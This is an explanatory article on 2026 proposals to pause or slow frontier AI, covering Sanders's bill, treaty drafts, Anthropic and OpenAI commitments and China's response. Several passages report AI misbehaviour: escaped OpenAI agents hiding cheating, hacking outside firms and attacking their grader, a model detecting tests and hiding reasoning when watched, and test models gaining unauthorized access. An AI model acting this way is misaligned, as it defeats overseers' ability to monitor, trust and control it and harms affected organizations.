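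The bill might still apply to existing models. Casar pointed to its ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Axios reported that the OpenAI agents that escaped in July had tried to hide their cheating, and a strict regulator could call that deception.

This American halt would not wait for international agreements, though the government would have to pursue them. The bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), though several AI company employees endorsed it. One of them, Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz, speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe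 for humanity".

### The same problem between countries

The developers' case against one company pausing alone doesn't directly apply to the law that campaigners demand. If Congress stopped OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on the same day, none of them could take the others' customers or researchers.

The developers reply that a national halt would create the same problem between countries. In September, Amodei wrote that the American lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down, and that if they slow by more than that lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump put it more bluntly in September, saying "Whoever wins superintelligence wins". He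 had decided to use "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

This reply is strongest against Sanders's bill and against PauseAI's call for the United States, or California alone, to stop now. It has little force against the draft treaty, because Scher and colleagues agree with the reply. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that an agreement binding only the United States and China might last a couple of years.

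Some developers have said they would accept a halt on those terms. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release issued earlier in 2026 by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries were pausing too. The release also quoted Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did.

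But by November Amodei was calling a stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He said it was undesirable partly because of authoritarian states, but also because he expects AI to bring great benefits and thinks companies can build it safely. If he is right about safety, even a perfectly enforced treaty could be a mistake. The campaigners therefore have to show that going ahead is too dangerous, as well as answer the concern about China.

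### Why they think going ahead is too dangerous

Campaigners start from the claim that nobody knows how to make much more capable AI safe. Engineers don't write a model's behavior line by line, and after training they understand very little of what its parameters mean. Scher and colleagues conclude that nobody can find a model's goals and correct them by hand. They point out that developers have not solved easier problems either, since users can still get models to break their safety rules, and models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite the companies' efforts to prevent it. The harder problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

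More recent evidence comes from the safety tests on Astra. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the model recognized about half of the tests as tests. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of safety if the model has identified the test, and testers can rely less on the log if the model can leave things out of it.

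None of this proves that safe superintelligence is impossible. Scher and colleagues say they don't fully defend their view of how hard alignment is. Their argument for a halt needs only a weaker premise, that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Many people outside the campaign groups put the danger about that high. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Amodei has put the chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization at 10–25%. People who accept such estimates can oppose a halt only if they think it would fail to reduce the risk or would require too great a sacrifice.

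One objection is that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause, or none, would be enough. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones would be more useful but also more dangerous if misaligned. They allow that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes".

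Campaigners also argue that competing companies should not judge their own risks, because they lose customers, investors and staff with every week of caution. Casar said that voluntary commitments, based on a company's own tolerance for risk, are "not how this works in any other industry". According to Rodriguez, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security, an expensive decision that she admires. But the testers then told the company that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and it released the model anyway. She adds that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

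Anthropic gave itself a similar exception, and Karnofsky's account of the pressure he felt to find that models had not crossed a danger threshold is hard to dismiss as campaign rhetoric. But this is mainly a reason to let someone outside the company decide. Many industries keep operating under a regulator that can refuse a product. The argument supports a halt only if the regulator could not judge the risk either. Scher and colleagues believe it could not, writing that nobody knows how to align advanced AI, "including regulators or an international standards body".

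The developers' remaining argument is that someone worse will build the technology if they don't. Any competitor can say the same, and according to Scher and colleagues, Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. Because the argument would justify any developer in going ahead, it gives none of them a reason to hold back, including the careless ones who supposedly make it necessary.

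The claim may still be true of each company, so most campaigners conclude that governments must act. Some also make a moral judgment about the individual companies. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason" to continue.

### Pause, negotiate, and only then resume

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to combine an early American halt with an answer to the worry about China. The AI Futures Project followed that scenario with *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation and not a forecast. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the order in which he and his colleagues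 think things should happen:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. Plan A would do, and so would the MIRI draft.
3. If the talks fail, and the Chinese Communist Party seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens, resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. At the same time, look for ways to slow China down and so gain more time.

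The overriding aim is to stop anyone from building AI that could threaten human existence until people know with high confidence how to make it safe. Lifland expects that learning how will take many years, far longer than the American lead in AI, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

The order matters because it signals a government's intentions. A government that proposes a treaty while its own companies race ahead may look as if it wants others to stop while it stays in front. Stopping first requires a real sacrifice, so it is harder to fake. Karnofsky expected outsiders to treat a pause by a single company as a false alarm, but that objection seems weaker when a government halts its whole industry.

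If the lead really is about six months, American negotiators would have only about that long to reach a deal before a Chinese company caught up, and arms control has often taken longer. Scher and colleagues note that the first START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent talks. China could keep talking while its companies closed the gap, and the American government would have to decide when the talks had failed while its own developers pressed to restart. The threat to resume gives China a reason not to stall, provided it believes the threat and fears an American superintelligence more than it wants its own. No government has tried this, so both the hope that China would agree and the worry that it would stall are guesses about how leaders would behave.

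### Where campaigners disagree

In *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, the Existential Risk Observatory describes a conditional treaty, under which countries would keep developing AI until AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable, and then pause. That should be easier for governments to sign, because they give up nothing until there is evidence of danger. But it relies on the institutes recognizing the danger early enough, and Anthropic found in its own tests that the evidence can stay ambiguous for a long time. Scher and colleagues also argue against waiting, because once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments have to control every use of it as well as the training of new ones, which would take much more intrusive measures.

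Groups that share a general aim can also split over a particular bill. The Alliance for Secure AI endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute, labor unions and religious organizations. But it did not endorse Sanders's ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. He had earlier urged Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to make an enforceable deal.

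The sharpest argument is about whether to work with the companies at all. The blogger Scott Alexander supports campaigning for a global pause, but objects to a strategy he calls SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Its supporters think companies and countries that take the danger seriously should stop even if others continue, and that worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. Alexander thinks a global pause is the best outcome but probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he argues, survival may depend on how well the leading companies handle alignment, and they would handle it worse if the people who care most about it had left.

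Mowshowitz thinks Alexander is badly wrong, and that people who quit the leading companies and raise the alarm obviously do have an effect. He also thinks the practical differences are smaller than they seem, since both men want a global pause. Much depends on how likely a pause is and how much safety staff could achieve inside the companies without one, and neither man can measure these well. Some employees have avoided choosing between working at the companies and campaigning for limits on them. Scholz endorsed a ban on his employer's most ambitious work while working at Google DeepMind, and Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did the same.

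### How they judged the companies' offers

The employee statement of July 2026 drew both relief and suspicion. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, listed complaints that the signatories were seeking rules that would protect their employers, showing off their virtue or being naive about China. Critics also asked why an industry needed Washington to stop work that it could stop itself. In September David Sacks, a former Trump official who warns that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, similarly dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Both campaigners for a halt and their opponents can therefore ask the companies why they don't act on their own.

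When Sanders introduced his bill, he rejected the idea of merely slowing down, saying that someone racing toward a cliff doesn't "just ease up on the gas pedal".

Lifland answered Amodei's November essay more favorably and in more detail, calling it a step in the right direction that did not go far enough. He supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, mandatory outside testing and embedded evaluators (outside assessors with roughly an employee's access). He also agrees that governments should be able to block a model, both before release and inside the company. He favors a waiting period for new models but wants it longer than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests.

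Amodei and Lifland disagree more about method. Amodei wants regulators to stop a model if its safeguards are inadequate for its abilities. Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. He expects regulators to face constant disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is still poor. With a cap, inspectors could at least compare a company's computing use with a numerical limit.

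Lifland also objects that Amodei seems to think a slowdown within the United States could make the risks very small. Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help, and the American lead would not last through a longer delay. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but that would still leave the judgment to Anthropic, which Sanders and Casar want to change by law.

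## The companies' 2026 proposals to slow down together

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved from asking for the option of a slowdown to carrying out small slowdowns of their own. Anthropic usually published first and OpenAI responded soon after, though OpenAI was the first of the two to halt any training. Their conditions for slowing down loosened over this period, but neither company agreed to stop AI development.

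### June: asking for the option

In February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone. *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4 by the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, set out what Anthropic would accept instead. The paper, by Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, is about recursive self-improvement, which it says has not arrived and is not inevitable, but "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Besides the figure for code written by Claude, it reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The amount of code is a weak measure of progress, but a jump of that size is hard to explain without the models.

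Anthropic's offer depended on "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" agreeing to stop on the same terms, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that the offer also required rules on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would oversee it. Favaro and Clark granted that one company could pause more easily alone, but expected this mainly to change who was in the lead.

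Taken literally, the condition about several countries ruled out a purely American pause. Chinese companies would presumably have to join, and nobody had a way to check whether they complied. In its June offer, Anthropic expressed willingness to join such a pause and promised to research the verification problem and meet with policymakers, other developers and civil society groups. It did not change what it was training.

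OpenAI answered within days. Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, proposed an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects and slow frontier development "when needed", The Decoder reported. Anthropic had instead described a bargain in which each company stops if the others do. Altman and Pachocki expected research done by AI to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI also wrote in early June that the safer future was one in which power is spread widely. A single body able to slow every developer would itself hold a good deal of power, which is in some tension with that view.

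### July: what the staff asked for

The employee statement of July 2026 spread the idea from two companies to most of the American industry. The website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) lists 1,171 signatories, slightly fewer than some reports gave. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the startup Thinking Machines. Amodei also signed, so the signatories included people with a say in what their companies did.

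The statement consists of six sentences of argument and one request. The signatories argue that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, that this could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that society may need to buy time. Since nobody wants to slow down alone and the tools for slowing everyone together don't exist, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

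The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown. Their statement sets no capability threshold or deadline, and they asked nothing of their own employers. Someone who wants a slowdown now could sign it, and so could someone who thinks one will probably never be necessary. That helps explain why senior scientists at rival companies signed the same text, but it also limits what readers can conclude from their signatures.

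Some of the personal comments below the statement go much further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Schulman's suggestion, which came closest to what happened next, was that companies start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's escaped agents broke into outside companies, including Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed the breach in July, and METR investigated and published its findings in late August. In September, Amodei drew on those findings to describe a swarm of agents that attacked outside systems without being asked to. The attacks had nothing to do with the agents' task. Some agents sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed, and the swarm tried to break into the program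 that graded its work.

The damage was small, but Amodei thought it would be a mistake to take comfort from this, because only the agents' limited abilities had kept them from doing worse. He worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a personal forecast, and it assumes that abilities keep growing at the recent rate while alignment does not improve. But a developer that accepts even part of it has a reason to slow the growth of its systems' abilities until it has improved their alignment.

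He also told other developers to act as if the incident had happened to them. Anthropic had experienced cases of its own. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the company's listing prospectus describes four models that reached real computer systems during safety tests, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. A testing partner had left the internet connection on by mistake. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had deliberately tried to escape human oversight, which makes these cases less alarming than OpenAI's, but one early model did obtain administrator access to an outside organization's system and saw someone's personal data.

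OpenAI slowed down in stages. In August it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release, while it hardened its research systems and extended its monitoring. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. The company later said that it had also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September.

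In early September, a few days after OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, it published two posts on its research. In one, the company reported that its agents now produced more than three days' worth of research for every day its human researchers worked, according to Fortune (2026). In the other, Pachocki said he believed no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* remarked that this sounded odd coming from the head of research at the company shipping fastest.

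### September: Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his first pacing essay on September 12, after several researchers had publicly left Anthropic. He wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His two reasons were the speed of self-improvement and the Hugging Face incident. He still thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense, because models at the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

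He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer takes in a standing team of embedded evaluators. They check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models during training as well as afterward.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
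3. The United States and other democracies seek an understanding with authoritarian governments, China above all, while keeping their controls on chip exports.

Anthropic committed to taking the first step immediately and on its own. Its evaluators would get desks, access badges and company laptops, according to an Associated Press report carried in Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale*. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because bank supervisors work for the government, while these evaluators were invited by the company.

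The second step relaxed what Anthropic had asked for in June by letting companies in democratic countries begin slowing down together before China agreed to anything. Amodei suggested that the US government might grant waivers from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. In the meantime, he wrote, companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

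The other chief executives replied quickly but briefly. Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said this had been a primary topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with employee-level access, a commitment outsiders could later check. Musk wrote, "Dario is right," but committed SpaceXAI to nothing. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had backed a joint pause in January, and in July he proposed a gate for frontier models.

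Anthropic committed to less than some readers assumed. In its prospectus, which became public on October 26, the company said it would accept evaluators even if other companies did not, but would do the rest only if the whole industry did, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Yet it also disclosed in the prospectus that it had recently delayed a training run on its own.

### November: a delay, a waiting period and a proposed law

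In a report early in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. METR attributed most of the gain to AI helping researchers rather than working alone. The figures appear in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile review of Amodei's proposals by a programmer who uses coding agents every day. The reviewer grants that this is an outside measurement, but notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

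On November 30 Amodei published his second essay. He outlined a law and listed what Anthropic had begun doing without one. The law would cover only companies at or near the frontier. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and safeguards that keep up with a model's abilities.

| Matter | What Anthropic has done or promised | What Amodei wants the law to require |
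|---|---|---|
| Outside scrutiny | Embedded evaluators have begun work, under an agreement with METR | Embedded evaluators at every frontier developer |
| Training | Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if the company is not satisfied by then | Tests by a public agency or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model's training or release |
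| Self-improvement | An experimental 14-day wait after training any model that "advances the frontier", before using it to make future models more capable | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps develop its successor |
| Use and release | Full internal deployment of one frontier model pushed back, and general release of some new models on hold | The same power to block |

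Anthropic used the six-week delay to move more staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible worry about one had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" for companies that are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

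The delay applies to the pretraining of one model. As Amodei describes it, Anthropic can still run smaller experiments, keep training models that have already finished pretraining, and sell its existing products. Campaigners mean much more than this by a pause, but the delay does restrict training, and Anthropic did not wait for anyone else to join.

### What a waiting period would do

The waiting period is meant to slow the loop in which each new model helps build the next. Without it, a company could put a new model to work on its successor the day training ended. During the wait, the company has to keep using the old model for that work and loses the extra help the new one would have given. Anthropic's waiting period exempts work on alignment, security and safety, which gives that work a short head start.

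The effect of the wait depends on how often new models are trained. If Anthropic trained a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the interval. A 90-day wait would take up nearly all of it, so each model would be almost out of date before it could help develop the next one.

If the loop sped up enormously, any wait would still set a minimum time between generations. If each model helped build the next, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The 14-day wait would barely slow today's development, and it would also do little to slow a runaway loop if each generation were a large improvement. Amodei defends it as enough to stop a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and says Anthropic may lengthen it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*,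 reports that Amodei regards it as a small first step toward a speed limit.

A company can also evade the rule by relabeling its work. Research on how to monitor a model may make the model more useful, and some alignment research improves how well a model follows instructions. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether the rule allows a project. Tech Trenches objects that he does not say anyone is checking the 14 days or keeping a public record of which jobs used the new model.

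### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for the whole industry. The first was that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second was that developers should pass each capability threshold only after showing that they have sufficient safeguards.

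OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to tell where a threshold lies. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

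Pachocki had published OpenAI's scores on November 22, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Models below 0.80 showed sharp jumps in hacking and mathematical ability, and at around 0.76 they began consistently solving long-unsolved mathematical problems, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the fall from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the probability models typically gave the right token rose from about 37% to about 47%. Small differences in the score can therefore separate very different models, so negotiators would have to argue over differences of a few hundredths.

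Perplexity scores are also hard to compare between companies, which divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. The measure misses much of what a model gains after pretraining, including the ability to reason step by step, so a company could stay within a limit on perplexity while its products became far more capable. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that Pachocki conceded both points. Outsiders can't reproduce the published scores because the test text is OpenAI's private code. Altman and Brockman would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, which may help, and Amodei welcomed it as a step toward a common measure.

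Their first principle goes further than anything in Amodei's plan. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding, so solving alignment would not by itself justify building it. PauseAI makes a similar case when it asks for democratic control as well as safety. In a post that day, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman said society should decide how much smarter than people AI should become, which he called "a very deep question". He admitted that this was not a natural position for someone who loves technological acceleration.

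The second principle could produce a pause. OpenAI favors making reliable monitoring the test for passing the first limit. If every developer agreed to that test and none could monitor its models reliably, all of them would have to stop there. Anthropic's 2023 policy worked in much the same way but bound only Anthropic. Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. Without those details, the proposal could mean a halt next year or no restriction at all.

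Amodei would leave the decision to the law, with public testers who could refuse, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards that developers share. Amodei wrote that nobody should expect big technology companies to solve the whole problem by regulating themselves. Tech Trenches cites that statement in criticizing Amodei's own 14-day rule.

Amodei's position is still far from the campaigners'. In the same essay he repeated that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". PauseAI and MIRI would forbid further training until developers have shown that they can do it safely. Amodei would let training continue unless an examiner finds that a particular model's safeguards fall short. When the evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic has found it often is, the campaigners' rule would stop development, while Amodei's may allow it, depending on how the examiner treats doubt.

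### Doubts about sincerity

Suspicion about Anthropic's motives began with the June essay. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing on June 1, three days before the essay came out, and announced the filing at the time (Anthropic, 2026). Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, said Anthropic wanted people to discuss "an option they don't actually plan to take". David Sacks summed up the company's message as a request for the government "to save us from... you". Outlook Business reported both remarks and a more favorable one from the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall, who thought the proposal was less far-fetched than it would have seemed not long before.

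Tech Trenches adds to the list of coincidences. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading on November 19. The second essay came eleven days after the listing. The reviewer admits there is no proof that anyone timed these events. Anthropic launched several models, filed twice for a listing and went public that year, so almost any date would have fallen near a commercial event. A source told The Wall Street Journal that the company had moved its listing to November before the public argument about safety began, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut To November*.

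Anthropic's stock rose by about 7% or 8% in early trading on November 30, which suggests that investors did not expect the delay to cost the company much. But Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day for unrelated reasons. Existing investors had also said that a slower schedule would not hurt near-term earnings, because demand for the current models was so strong. If so, a six-week delay was a small financial sacrifice in the short run, though it might cost more later.

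More than a month before the essay, Anthropic had also disclosed in its prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month", and had listed this among the risks to investors. Tech Trenches says Anthropic presented the same delay as a danger before the listing and as leadership after it. The two descriptions are compatible, since slowing down for safety can cost shareholders money. The stated reasons differ slightly, though. In the prospectus, Anthropic said it wanted better protection against the theft of its model weights and intellectual property, which any company with valuable secrets would want. Amodei also cited the quality of the next model's alignment.

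Early disclosure makes the delay more believable. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Outsiders can't check the original November date or whether the run would have started then. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the passage about the delay on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One commenter asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and turned to the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, a fake pause would probably lead someone inside to blow the whistle. Embedded evaluators would be a better safeguard than relying on a whistleblower. With access like an employee's, they could look at the training schedule and report whether the delay was real, if Anthropic let them publish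 the answer.

Customers saw no slowdown, since new Claude models kept arriving. These releases don't show that Amodei broke his word, because he had said in September that pacing did not mean halting, and the models released that autumn had presumably been trained earlier. Anthropic had also made a bigger sacrifice earlier in the year, with less publicity, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company interested only in publicity would more likely have made its announcement then.

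A leaked draft bill gives the critics stronger evidence. In October Politico reported on the bill, which Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Two days later an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part about state laws. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of Amodei, strongly agrees with him on both points. Either Anthropic changed its mind or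 its lobbyists had been asking for less than its chief executive wanted. The text it supports in the next Congress should show which.

By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. This is a harder problem for the speed limit, because Amodei is asking Congress to restrain the process on which his company expects its success to depend. He might sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still plan to win if there isn't one, as a company caught in a collective action problem would. Roger Dearnaley, a LessWrong commenter, defends this as rational. He argues that if things have roughly an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves fast and only 60% when a rival does, stopping alone is a bad bet. His percentages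 are illustrative, and the argument depends on Anthropic being much safer than the rival.

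## The case against any slowdown

Some critics, including the US president, think a slowdown would do harm even if the companies were sincere and all of them took part. Most of the critics who doubt the companies' sincerity, by contrast, want them to do more.

### The fear of losing to China

President Trump responded to Amodei's September essay the day after it came out. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and wanted the United States to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". A day later he called the companies' concerns "a hoax" in a live phone call with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Later that month he signed the White House Accord,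 a set of voluntary commitments, with leading AI companies.

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter", and that even America's large defense budget would not protect it (Bloomberg, *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*). If AI determines which country is strongest, the winner can set the terms for everything else, including AI safety. A slowdown that makes a Chinese victory even slightly more likely might then do more harm than good.

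Bessent also thinks the US lead makes diplomacy possible. He said in June that China was willing to discuss AI because the United States was ahead, according to Guancha's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese news report on the speech. On this view, a government that slows down first gives up its bargaining power. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect instead that stopping first would persuade China that the United States was serious.

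A joint slowdown by the US and China would not remove the worry, because both could keep building power plants and data centers, and the country that built more would have an advantage when training resumed. In 2025, China added generating capacity equal to 40% of the US grid, according to *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Any advantage for China would be smaller if it still lacked advanced chips, and a treaty could limit chips as well as training.

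Amodei accepts much of this argument. He wants American companies to slow down by no more than their lead allows, and he expects export controls to widen that lead over the next three to five years, according to *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (Kumari, 2026). Unlike the administration, he is willing to give up some of the lead for safety. Campaigners answer that nobody wins by building a system they can't control. Bessent's ranking of the dangers holds only if the winner stays in control of what it builds, and he has not explained why it would.

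Others doubt that a lead in models turns into power so quickly. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a critique in the ChinAI newsletter, objects to Anthropic's assumption that armies could put new AI capabilities into the field almost at once. If armies need years to absorb them, being a few months behind matters less and a short slowdown is safer. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that the long-run winner will be whoever best turns AI into broad economic and social gains (Capelouto, 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*).

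### Why Beijing saw a "Cold War playbook"

In his September essay, Amodei asked China to cooperate eventually and Washington to restrain China in the meantime. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centers abroad, and stop "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model.

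The state-run newspaper Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Its commentary objected that Amodei would first cut off China's supplies to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a joint slowdown, with conditions, according to HK01's *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展*. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's commerce ministry, which saw "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian, a researcher at Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

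China's foreign ministry was milder. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

The Chinese complaint has substance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's computing power. Kumari reports Amodei's answer, which is that the two sides could start by prohibiting certain dangerous uses of AI or testing models for acute risks, and that he would sign a broader deal only with strong verification. MIRI's draft treaty addresses the complaint more directly, since China would lead the coalition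 alongside the United States and could veto its technical decisions.

Some Chinese critics of the plan take the danger seriously. Hu Xijin (2026), a nationalist commentator and former editor of Global Times, wrote in *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* that he believed Amodei really did want to reduce the risks, but also wanted to turn the slowdown into a cage for Chinese AI. An editorial in China Daily, another state newspaper, compared the American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. It also said China and the United States should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses 'self-serving' AI slowdown call*.

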